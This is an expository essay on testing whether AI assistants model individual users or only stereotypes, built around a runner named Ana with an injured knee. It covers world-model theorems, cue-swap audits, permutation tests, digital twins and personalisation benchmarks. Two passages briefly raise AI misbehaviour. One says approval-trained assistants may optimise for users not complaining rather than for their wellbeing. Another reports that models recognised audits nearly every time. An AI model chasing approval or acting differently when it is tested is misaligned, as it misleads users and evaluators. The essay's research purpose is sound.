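Every successful regulator has such an interpretation, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. The assistant that sends everyone the same gentle plan resembles the doorstop, while one that asks Ana each week whether her knee hurts and adjusts the next week's runs is more like the detective.

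In this approach, the model depends partly on the observer. The patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system, but many interpretations can fit the same system, so different observers might attribute different beliefs to it. Such an interpretation is good enough for predicting what the assistant will do, but it doesn't show which representation, if any, the assistant uses when it writes Ana's plan.

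### What general agents must know

The theorem of Richens and colleagues is much stronger, and its "model" is a substantial one. By a world model they mean a good estimate of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances P that state s′ will follow when the agent takes action a in state s. They consider an agent that can pursue any goal made up of at most n successive steps. For each goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A tester who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can then estimate every transition probability with an error of at most

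√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with even odds and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.07 when the agent can handle goals of 100 steps. With goals of two steps, it is about 0.75, which is too loose to be informative.

The proof uses bets. Suppose that each hard run has a 35% chance of making a knee hurt. For the next 20 hard runs, the tester offers the agent two goals, pain after at most k of them or pain after more than k, and the agent must commit to one with its first action. A perfect agent picks the likelier goal, which is "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The tester divides the switching point, 7, by 20 and gets 0.35. The agent never states this probability, but it could not have chosen well without in some sense having the information.

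Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the method in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. Since the method needs only the agent's choices, it also works when a company keeps a model's activations private.

The theorem's assumptions are restrictive, however. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and fixed transition probabilities, and every state must be reachable from every other. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as establishing that world models are necessary for general-purpose agents, but its summary omits these conditions. A person does not meet the theorem's assumptions. Ana's chance of pain will fall as her knee heals, she can't return to never having been injured, and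 the assistant sees only what she tells it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the restrictions. The extended theorem covers agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent with a larger δ could toss a coin for every bet and reveal nothing. The theorem also covers environments that the agent cannot fully observe, even ones in which all states look the same to it. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent that chooses well among the goals must know how those states behave.

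Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the agent need not know the hidden world at all. This matters for models of people. "Ana's knee stays healthy" is a goal about a hidden state, whereas "Ana reports no pain" is a goal about an observation. An assistant trained with rewards for users' approval is pursuing something more like the second goal, so it might learn which plans Ana complains about without representing anything about her knee.

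The theorem may not apply to assistants that deal with one request at a time. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's choices can be optimal for goals that concern only the next step and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. Writing a single training plan is probably closer to that case than to pursuing a goal that takes 100 steps.

Even an assistant that met every condition might not model Ana. Suppose half of all runners have a bad knee and a 60% chance of pain after a hard run, while the others have a 10% chance. If every run in the bet is by a different runner chosen at random, the chance of pain is 35%, and an agent that knows this figure will bet perfectly, even though the figure is wrong for every individual runner. The theorem would require the agent to have the right figure for Ana only if facts about her were part of the environment's state and the agent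 had to achieve long goals for runners like her.

The word "model" can hide these differences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that people now apply "world model" to video generators, simulators and predictors of many kinds, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Richens and colleagues similarly locate the model in the agent's policy, but they state that their proof does not show that the agent uses the model for anything, such as planning.

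### When an internal state counts as a representation

Looking inside a system requires knowing what to look for. Harding's three conditions (information, use and possible error) give mixed results for the systems philosophers have argued about, so the table also records whether a system uses a single state to produce many different replies.

| System | Information about Ana's knee | Use | Possible error | One state serves many replies |
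|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends every runner the same gentle plan | No | No | No | No |
| Compiles a file on Ana, deletes it and prints a standard answer | Yes, until it deletes the file | No | Doubtful, since nothing depends on the file | No |
| ELIZA, after storing "My knee hurts" | Yes | Yes, when it repeats the sentence | Yes, if the sentence is false | No |
| Lookup table, after Ana mentions her knee | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she was joking | No |
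| Chinese Room with a circle on the scratch paper | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she was joking | Yes, if many rules consult the circle |

ELIZA stored some of its users' sentences and reused them when it had no better response. If a user had mentioned her boyfriend, ELIZA might later print a question about whether her latest remark had anything to do with him. By Harding's conditions, the stored sentences seem to be a small user model, though ELIZA does little with them beyond repeating the user's words.

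The lookup table was supposed to show why internals matter, but it meets all three conditions. After Ana mentions her knee, the machine is at a different place in the table, and that place carries information about the injury, determines the next reply and will mislead if she was joking. Yetman's requirement that the behaviour survive small changes in circumstances does not exclude the table either, because it has an entry for every change.

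The table has no single place where it records the injury. An engineer who learned that Ana's knee was fine would have to rewrite the reply in every conversation where the knee matters, whereas the man in the Chinese Room would only have to erase a circle. It seems sensible to also require a single record when testing for a user model, since a model is useful largely because one fact about a person can guide many decisions. The requirement should be a matter of degree, because a real assistant might record an injury one way when it plans runs and another way when it recommends shoes.

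Testers most easily overlook the condition that a representation must be able to be wrong. Suppose that a pattern of activations appears whenever a user with an injured knee asks for help, and also when a healthy physiotherapist asks about a patient. The pattern might stand for "this user has an injured knee", in which case it is wrong about the physiotherapist, or for "this conversation is about an injured knee", in which case it is right both times. Testers can't tell which reading is correct from how often the pattern appears, but they can from its effects. If the physiotherapist then asks for a running plan for herself and gets one for somebody with a bad knee, the assistant is treating the injury as hers, which supports the first reading.

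## Designing a behavioural test that isolates the person

Many companies do not let outsiders record their models' activations, so a tester often sees only inputs and outputs. Freedman's formula suggests keeping the ordinary inputs the same and changing the person. Since a language model receives only cues about a person, the tester has to keep the request the same and change the cues. Most of the work is finding cues that differ in the fact of interest and in little else.

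### Choosing the request and the cues

The request should stay the same word for word, and a single message is easier to keep fixed than a conversation. When Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues tested ChatGPT for OpenAI in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), they reused only the first message of each chat. They point out that one cannot replay a whole chat under another user's name, because the user might have written something else after a different first reply.

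A single request is a weak basis for a general conclusion. In one example, a user asked for 5 projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects depended on the user's name, but changing "5" to "some" gave both names the same mix.

The tester also needs to control the cues in each input. Suppose the software stores the note "User has an injured knee" for Ana. Ben needs a note of about the same length that is irrelevant to running, such as "User has a broken kettle". Otherwise his plan might differ from hers merely because her input contains an extra sentence. The names are also cues, so the tester should repeat the test with the notes exchanged. If whoever has the knee note gets the gentler plan both times, the names are not the cause.

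Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used a hobby as the irrelevant detail when they re-examined a report of demographic bias in how language models judge applicants. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The models rated two applicants as equal when they differed only in race or only in a hobby. But being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic effect they measured. The models also recognized transparent audits nearly every time, so test messages should look like ordinary ones.

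### Telling a difference from chance

Comparing one plan for Ana with one for Ben proves very little, because plans for Ana also vary from one attempt to the next. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a procedure that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester collects several outputs from each condition, measures how much they vary within and between conditions, and shuffles the condition labels to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

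Here is an invented example. The tester asks for a plan for the first week of training, five times with each note, and adds up the kilometres:

- Ana: 12, 15, 10, 14, 12
- Ben: 21, 18, 24, 20, 21

Two of Ana's plans differ by 2.4 km on average and two of Ben's by 2.6 km, so the average within a person is 2.5 km. One of Ana's plans and one of Ben's differ by 8.2 km on average, which is 5.7 km more than the average within a person.

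If the notes made no difference, the labels "Ana" and "Ben" would be arbitrary, and every way of dividing the ten plans into two labelled groups of five would be equally likely. The tester can therefore calculate the result for all 252 divisions. Only the real division and the same division with the names exchanged give 5.7 km or more, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the assistant passes.

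With 20 plans each there would be about 138 billion divisions, too many to go through, so the tester shuffles the labels at random B times instead. If c of the shuffles give a result at least as large as the real one, then

p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

*Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) uses 10,000 shuffles for each comparison of this kind. The tester must shuffle the outputs themselves rather than their pairwise differences. Each of the ten plans enters into nine of those differences, so the differences are not independent, and shuffling them would give a misleading p-value.

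The table applies the test to some of the systems that passed Freedman's version. The random generator picks distances between 10 and 30 km. In this example, it gives Ana 11, 27, 24, 14 and 13, and it gives Ben 22, 12, 29, 16 and 20. For the other programs, the tester scores two plans 0 if their wording is identical and 1 if it is not.

| System | Measure | Within a person | Between Ana and Ben | Passes |
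|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that allows for the knee | Distance | 2.5 km | 8.2 km | Yes |
| Random generator | Distance | 8.3 km | 7.4 km | No |
| One plan with the user's name at the top | Wording | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The same program, with names masked | Wording | 0 | 0 | No |
| Two plans, chosen by odd or even account number, with names masked | Wording | 0 | 1, if one number is odd and the other even | Yes |

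The random generator now passes no more than one test in 20, the rate that a threshold of 0.05 allows. The program that inserts names still passes unless the tester replaces every name in the outputs with the same placeholder.

Masking does not catch the program that uses account numbers. For that, the tester needs several accounts with identical cues. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (*Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, 2017)

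 used such a control to study search engines. Its gender experiment had four accounts, labelled male, female, other and, as the control, female again. Each account ran the same 120 searches every day for 30 days. Differences between the two female accounts measured the noise, and only differences beyond that counted as personalisation. If the tester puts each of Ana's five plans on a separate account, there is only a 1 in 16 chance that all five numbers are odd or all are even. Otherwise her own plans will differ from one another, and the program will lose most of its apparent sensitivity to her. Alternating Ana's requests with Ben's also helps, because a busy server then affects both.

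A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. If the assistant allows for the knee in only one plan in ten, there is a 59% chance that none of Ana's five plans will do so. The measure may also miss the relevant change, since a count of kilometres does not show whether Ana's plans replace hill sprints with swimming. Rauba and colleagues convert each output into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compare those lists. They warn that even then, a negative result means only that the chosen measure detected no shift.

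### Requests that should and should not depend on the person

The tester should also include requests to which the knee is irrelevant. An assistant that models Ana sensibly will let her knee affect a training plan and advice on whether to take up squash, but its answer to 17 × 23 and its letter to the bank will stay much the same. If the letter changes as well, the assistant may be reacting to the presence of any medical note, or mentioning the knee wherever it can.

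Before seeing any outputs, the tester has to sort the requests by whether the answer should depend on who asks, which can require expertise. For example, extreme tiredness with nausea is not an emergency for most men, but it is a symptom of a heart attack for many women. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, wrote questions whose answers should not depend on who asks, and had a doctor check the medical ones.

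Testing more requests also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 requests to which the person makes no difference, and a threshold of 0.05 for each, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. A common remedy, the Holm correction, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on. No result is then significant unless the smallest p-value is at most 0.0025. This requires at least six plans per person, for which the lowest possible p-value is 2/924, or about 0.0022.

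### OpenAI's name-swap study

Eloundou and colleagues applied several of these precautions to ChatGPT on a large scale. ChatGPT could store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it could access the name in about 15% of a user's chats. The team took real first messages covering 66 common tasks and generated replies to each under different stored names. They tested six models.

One of the six, GPT-4o, also judged the replies. For each pair, it assessed whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reinforce a harmful stereotype, without being told who had received which. The team also replaced users' names in the replies with a placeholder, because GPT-4o tended to rate any reply that addressed the user by name as a stereotype.

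To allow for chance, they subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of ordinary ones. Suppose men and women asking about "ECE" each get teaching projects half the time and engineering projects half the time. In 25% of pairs the woman gets teaching and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another 25% the reverse happens, so the net score is 0.

On random English messages, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was highest for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, scored above 2% for writing stories, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The team found no significant difference in the quality of replies. GPT-4o's ratings correlated well with human ratings for gender (0.86) but much less for comparisons of Hispanic and White names (0.34), so the results on race are less reliable.

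These low rates are weak evidence about whether ChatGPT modelled its users, because a first name carries little information about a person and the score counts only differences that reflect harmful stereotypes. Rates were roughly twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a profile the user had written. This may be because the profile came with an instruction that it was irrelevant to 99% of requests. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that swapping names cannot detect the effects of what people write about or how they write.

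### Topics that stand in for the person

Kearney and colleagues tried to capture those effects with real conversations. They placed each of 8,011 conversations, from 1,396 people, before questions about medicine, law, government benefits, politics and salaries, and checked whether two models' answers differed between groups of users. In some subject areas, the answers for Black and White users, or for women and men, differed significantly on more than half the questions. At a significance threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce differences on about 5% of questions. They concluded that language models are extremely sensitive to signs of identity in people's writing.

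Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, largely repeated this experiment with three newer or smaller models and measured the size of the differences. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap between two groups averaged $342 and was at most $883. In the other subject areas, the gap was at most about two questions out of 50. Individual conversations, by contrast, could shift the recommended salary by as much as $20,000.

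The two sets of results are compatible. Kearney and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can shift without changing the answer, and for medicine and law they chose the questions each model was least certain about. Their method was well suited to detecting small effects, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the effects were small.

To find out what was behind the larger differences between conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared the users' demographic attributes with many features of the text, including emotion, politeness and topic. Topic was generally the best predictor. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about tight budgets or looking for work led to lower ones. They then compared pairs of users directly. These are the average differences between the salaries that one model, Gemma, recommended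 to the two members of a pair:

| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to the difference, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25. Most of the difference remains when topic and group are the same. That part can't come from random word choice, because the models always chose the most likely word. Some of it may come from the crude classification of topics, which sorted the conversations into 22 clusters and a remainder.

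Conversation topics can also create a gap between groups, even when the model infers nothing about the user. Younger people talk more about looking for work, and these conversations lower the salary the model recommends, so younger people get slightly lower recommendations. A tester who compared only age groups might wrongly conclude that the model had inferred its users' ages.

The same mistake is easy to make with Ana. If her stored conversations are about sports injuries and Ben's are about cooking, her plan may be gentler because injuries were mentioned, regardless of who had them. A better comparison keeps the topic the same and changes only who is injured. In one version Ana writes that she has hurt her knee, and in the other that her brother has hurt his. An assistant that represents whose injury it is should give Ana a gentler plan only in the first case.

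### Conclusions that change with the cue

A tester can convey the same fact about a user in many ways, and the choice affects the result. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues to a user's age, gender or ethnicity. Four gave either a name or an explicit statement, placed in the user's message or in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other two were earlier conversations, written by real people or generated by a language model. The researchers tested each cue on seven models with 1,666 questions and collected three answers to every prompt, for a total of about 10.5 million answers.

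They then looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. Names in the system prompt produced such differences in one combination, explicit statements in the user's message in 20, and real conversations, the most natural cue, in nine. In seven of those nine, no other cue led to exactly the same conclusions. A tester would have reported almost no dependence on the user from names alone, but dependence in most combinations from explicit statements alone.

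Despite this, answers under different cues correlated strongly, at 0.91 to 0.96, probably because answers vary much more between questions than between users. Two cues can therefore produce very similar answers overall but still differ in which users get the higher salary.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) removed most of this variation by measuring how far each cue moved the answer to a question from the answer given without a cue. They used 14.8 million prompts and three models, and added dialect to the list of cues. The shifts depended more on the type of cue than on the group it was meant to signal. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when both groups were signalled by the same type of cue, but shifts for the same group correlated at only about 0.66 across different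 types of cue.

Even the direction of the difference varied between cues. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task that Tonneau and colleagues tested, at least two cues to race gave clearly opposite results. A tester who relied on one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender.

Both teams recommend using several cues, and Tonneau and colleagues advise reporting each cue's result separately. For Ana, the tester could reveal the injury through a stored note, her request, an old conversation, or a remark about her next physiotherapy appointment. If her plan becomes gentler in all four cases, the assistant is probably not just reacting to one particular phrase. If the plan becomes gentler only when she mentions the knee in her request, the assistant may simply be following what looks like an instruction.

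### What a passed test establishes

An assistant that passes every part of this test is responding to cues about the person, but the test does not show how it uses them. The note about the knee may only have triggered a stock warning, and when the cue is a name or a writing style, the assistant may have applied a stereotype.

Tonneau and colleagues translated requests into African American Vernacular English and asked three models to guess the user's race. One model, OLMo 2, never guessed that these users were Black, yet its advice changed more with the dialect than the other two models' advice did. It may have been responding to the form of the sentences without classifying the user at all. However, its activations could still have carried information about the user's race, because a guess is only an output.

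Across the three models, the answers varied with the prompt's reading level in all nine combinations of model and task, and with the model's own guess about race in seven. An answer can therefore depend on several things at once, and a tester can rule out some of them with further comparisons. If mentioning her brother's injured knee doesn't change Ana's plan, then the word "knee" alone isn't triggering a stock warning, although "my knee" still could be.

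## Distinguishing a model of one person from a stereotype of a group

Suppose Ana is 58 and Ben is 30, and the assistant has both ages on file. If it gives all older runners gentler training plans, Ana could get the gentler plan in every comparison a tester tries, even if the assistant has no model of her as an individual. To show that the assistant models Ana, a tester has to show that information about her helps it plan for her more than information about a similar runner does.

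### Inferring a group from stereotyped cues

A model can respond to a user's age or sex even if the user never states it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) tested whether language models infer a user's group from what the user likes. They collected 404 foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. Some were neutral, such as bread and water, but most matched a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian people, beer for men, going to the mall for teenagers and laziness for poorer people. The stereotypes were largely American and covered 12 of the study's 13 groups, since the researchers found none for non-binary people.

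The researchers used templates to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations. After an introduction, the simulated user asked for advice about six items in a row, either all neutral or all stereotypical of one group. The researchers tested three small open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They asked each model directly ("What is my race?") and also made requests for which the user's group would matter, such as a story about a festival of the user's own culture. They also applied probes to the models' activations and measured how unlikely each group's name was, under each model, at the end of a sentence about the user.

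When users had not stated their group, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers to the direct question. But after conversations about stereotypically Asian items, the probes classified 98.8% of Gemma's users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figure was 24.6%, compared with zero after neutral conversations. Stereotypes about teenagers, women, men and Hispanic people, among others, also had significant effects on both models.

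A probe might be detecting that a conversation is about Asian food, not that the user is Asian. Some of Llama's answers to other requests are better evidence that it inferred the user's ethnicity. When a user with stereotypically Asian tastes asked for a story about a festival, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. But it may have just continued with the food already in the conversation.

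Conversations are most useful for testing whether a system models an individual rather than a stereotype when the user states one identity and then mentions something stereotypically associated with another. For example, a user might say he is a man and then ask about clothing design. A system that models him should go by what he said about himself.

Stating an identity reduced the effect of the stereotypes, but often not enough. Gemma did worst with users who were White or non-binary, or whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. For these users, the probes chose the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Llama and OLMo mostly retained the stated identity except for gender, where the probes on Llama were wrong up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma's answers also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often in requests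 for which gender mattered.

The researchers could largely correct these errors by adding the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations. The stated group was then the least surprising one in more than 77% of conversations. The method worked less well when users had not stated a group. Pushing the activations towards "no information" generally made the models mention the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to the indirect requests.

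### The individual gain

When Ana's statements conflict with a stereotype, a tester can see whether the system drops a wrong guess about her group, but not how much it knows about her beyond her group. To measure that, the tester can collect a set of Ana's choices, show the system some of them, and ask it to predict the rest.

The tester then repeats the predictions with other information in place of Ana's history. With no information, the system can only predict what most people would choose. With a demographic profile, it can predict what people like Ana would choose. Finally, the tester gives it the history of another member of her group, Clara, who has the same age, sex and occupation. Clara's history should cover the same topics as Ana's, because topics alone can change a model's answers. The individual gain is

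accuracy with the person's own history − accuracy with a same-group stranger's history

Here is an invented example with 20 held-out choices, such as whether Ana would rather run before breakfast or after work:

| Source of the prediction | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The most common choice | 11 |
| Ana's demographic profile | 12 |
| Clara's history | 12 |
| Ana's own history | 15 |
| Ana's own choices when asked again two weeks later | 17 |

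The individual gain is 15/20 − 12/20, or 15 percentage points, but one person is not enough to establish it. Suppose that on five questions only one of the two histories leads to a correct prediction, Ana's on four and Clara's on one. If each history were equally likely to be the correct one, Ana's would still win at least four of the five 19% of the time. The tester should therefore average over many people, and preferably over several strangers for each, since Clara might be unusually similar or dissimilar to Ana.

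The last row matters because people do not always repeat their own answers. Clara's history yields 12 correct answers and Ana's yields 15, so using Ana's history closes 60% of the gap between 12 and Ana's own score of 17. Researchers often divide by the person's consistency instead, which gives 88% (15/17) for Ana's history. The same calculation gives 71% (12/17) for Clara's history, so the 88% overstates how much Ana's history contributes.

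A system's accuracy in predicting a person's answers can exceed the person's own consistency. If Ana says "yes" to a question 90% of the time, independently on each occasion, two of her answers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a system that always predicts "yes" is right 90% of the time.

### Simulations of interviewed people

The best-known attempt to predict individual answers is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer asked 1,052 American adults about their lives and views, for roughly two hours each. A language model then received each person's transcript and answered survey questions as that person. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports the 2024 version's results on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The simulations matched participants'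 answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations based on demographics alone scored about 70% on the same scale.

Park and colleagues have since revised the study, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and adding more baselines. These are the results for 150 survey questions, with the last column calculated from the first:

| Source of the prediction | Agreement with the person | Divided by the person's consistency |
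|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predictions from a demographic profile score only about one point higher than always choosing the most common answer, while predictions from the interview and survey answers together score 12.4 points higher than those from the profile. The larger gain is good evidence that the model used facts about the person, although it is not strictly an individual gain, because the comparison is with a profile rather than a stranger's interview. Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the input, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one scored question in ten and gave a basis for inferring about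 four in ten.

They also checked whether each simulation agreed more with its own person or with a baseline simulation given no information about anyone. Simulations given only demographics agreed with the baseline 75% of the time and with the person 61%. Simulations given interviews and surveys agreed with the baseline 64% of the time and with the person 73%. These also agreed with the person more often than with a prediction from age, gender, race, ideology and party, though only by 3.6 points.

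None of this helped to predict behaviour in five economic games, in which participants decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics, and 0.28 when the average choice was used as the prediction for everyone. A system may therefore have a useful model of someone's attitudes but fail to predict what they do with money.

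### Digital twins and individual-level correlation

A digital twin is a simulation of one real person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building digital twins, with answers from more than 2,000 Americans to more than 500 questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new studies with 1,784 of these people. It compares their answers with those of twins that GPT-4.1 produced from their earlier answers, on 164 outcomes such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job.

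They measured accuracy as one minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, and they measured correlation across people, separately for each outcome:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

(The correlation without personal information is above zero because some participants saw different versions of a question.)

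Hundreds of answers about a person thus added almost nothing to accuracy, and the difference from demographics was not significant, but they did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only demographics might both answer 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The average error is one point in both cases, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly.

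The twins were also closer to the demographic simulations (an average difference of 0.132) than to the people they represented (0.252). Using other models and settings did not change the results much, and the best version reached a correlation of 0.232. Park and colleagues got much better results on survey attitudes, which may be partly due to their newer model. But they predicted attitudes from life interviews and other attitudes, whereas Peng and colleagues tested the twins on new and more varied tasks. The poor results on the economic games suggest that a history's content matters at least as much as its length.

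The correlation between predictions and answers also has to hold across people. Suppose nearly every runner likes rest days and hates hill sprints. Predictions that Ana does too will correlate well with her answers across questions, but they would match Clara's answers equally well. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured this within-person correlation for 1,000 people and 55 questions from the World Values Survey. Models given no information about the person still scored between 0.34 and 0.60. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore calculates correlations across questions and across people separately.

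### When the group label outweighs the person

Zhong and colleagues tested whether demographic profiles make a model's answers for a person more typical of that person's group. They measured the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer to the group's median answers than the person's real answers were, and estimated that this would be about 50% by chance. With profiles, the share was 55% to 83% for five of the seven models, and shuffling the group labels could not account for these results. The same five models also matched people's answers better with a profile than without one.

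This is weaker evidence of a failure to model individuals than it looks. A model given only a demographic profile has no other information about the person, so it is reasonable for it to predict something close to the group's typical answer. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the profiles with conversations, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, but the correlation between its answers and people's answers also fell, from 0.61 to between 0.54 and 0.57. Its answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the person's. The conversations could hardly have helped, because another model had written them from the same demographic profiles.

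A better test gives the model individual information and a group label that may conflict with it. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave eleven open models eight of a respondent's real survey answers, plus either the respondent's own demographic record or a randomly chosen person's. One of their two surveys covered 1,000 people and 63 questions about economic inequality. In reality, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or funds outside retirement accounts than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. When the models received a randomly chosen person's record, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points between these two income groups if respondents were grouped by the income in the prompt, and by 2 points if they were grouped by their actual income.

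The eight real answers contained relevant information. A statistical model with the same inputs also followed the labels, but when Wang and colleagues sorted its predictions by people's actual attributes, it still reproduced 27% of the real differences between groups, compared with 12% for the typical language model. A tester could run the same kind of test with Ana by keeping her training history the same and changing her stated age from 58 to 28. Some change in the plan would be sensible, but if it becomes the one a typical 28-year-old gets, her history has very little influence on it.

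Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Even when given the right record, the typical model tested by Wang and colleagues produced group differences about a fifth as large as the real ones. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports exaggerated differences instead. Political views explain about 10% of the real variation in attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' answers.

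A model can understate the difference between two groups while exaggerating how alike the members of each group are. Suppose two equally large groups have average answers 2 points apart, with a standard deviation of 3 within each group. Group membership then explains 10% of the variation in answers. If a model halves the gap to 1 point but shrinks the standard deviation within each group to 0.35, membership explains 67%. A check on group averages would miss the lost variation within groups, which is why *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) warns against treating the recovery of group patterns as validation of individual twins.

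### Benchmarks for personalisation

Personalisation benchmarks test whether a system can use someone's history, usually without asking it to impersonate them. The widely used LaMP has seven tasks, including predicting the rating in a user's product review and writing a headline for a user's article. Many newer benchmarks compare several ways of supplying the history. *VIBE-Bench* (2026), for instance, has baselines with no history, the full history, a summary and retrieved excerpts, as well as a model trained further on personal data. If a system does better with the history than without it, the history helps, but another user's history might help as much.

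Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, examined this problem on an older LaMP task, sorting news articles into 15 categories. Their system received six earlier articles from the same user. They tested it on 1,605 articles from 323 users and then replaced the histories:

| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Artificial, from other users' articles with matching categories and similar text | 78.4% |
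| None, with a model trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, with a model trained on histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

The apparent gain from using a person's own history is 10.1 points over a random user's history, 3.6 over a similar user's and 0.9 over the artificial history. Most of the 10.1 points come from the harm done by an irrelevant history, since a model given a random user's history scores 7.9 points below one trained to work without any. The individual gain can therefore be positive even when a person's own history is useless, if the stranger's is misleading. A tester should also check that a model given the person's own history beats the one trained without any, as it did here by 2.3 points.

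All but a few of these users had also appeared in the training data. When Romanova and colleagues trained new models on half of the users at a time, using a user's own history instead of a similar user's improved accuracy by 3.2 points for users the model had trained on and by 0.65 for the others, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models may have learned users' habits in training and then used the histories to recognise them. The researchers also trained a model with each user's history permanently replaced by the same similar user's, and accuracy was still 78.9%. The model may have used the borrowed history to identify the user. Remembering a user's habits does count as having information about her, but it doesn't help the model with new users.

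The choice of score also affects the result. *Less Is Personal* (2026) reports that swapping histories between users with matching content lowered an index of output quality only from 100.0 to 99.1. A more sensitive measure, how much the history raised the probability of the user's real text, fell by about 40%, which means a stranger's history still provided more than half of the benefit.

Raw benchmark scores are hard to interpret without comparing them to the scores models get when given a similar person's data. In *APeB* (2026), which tests product recommendations, six models with the same memory software ranked the target product first between 24.1% (GPT-5.5) and 26.1% of the time. These figures do not measure how often the models would have succeeded with a similar customer's purchase history.

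### Simulating a person and talking to one

In the twin studies, a model received a file on one person and an instruction to answer as that person. An assistant talking to Ana has no such instruction and often no file. It has to learn facts about her from what she writes, keep them separate from facts about her brother, and use them without pretending to be her.

Simulating a person and assisting them can also require different outputs. Suppose Ana is stubborn and would do hill sprints on an injured knee. A good simulation of Ana would have her do the sprints, whereas a good assistant with the same information would leave them out of her plan. A high individual gain in simulation therefore shows that a model can extract individual information from a history, but not whether it does so when it gives advice. Conversely, an assistant might keep track of Ana's knee injury but be very poor at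 predicting how she votes.

Ordinary assistants can also have information about users without adapting to them. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) points out that most benchmarks test either whether a system remembers a preference or whether it acts on one, and that the only earlier benchmark to test both used different preferences for each. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) describes speech models that could classify a speaker's age or gender but often failed to adapt when asked to. For gender, the models that adapted more on request also tended to behave more stereotypically when they had not been asked to adapt.

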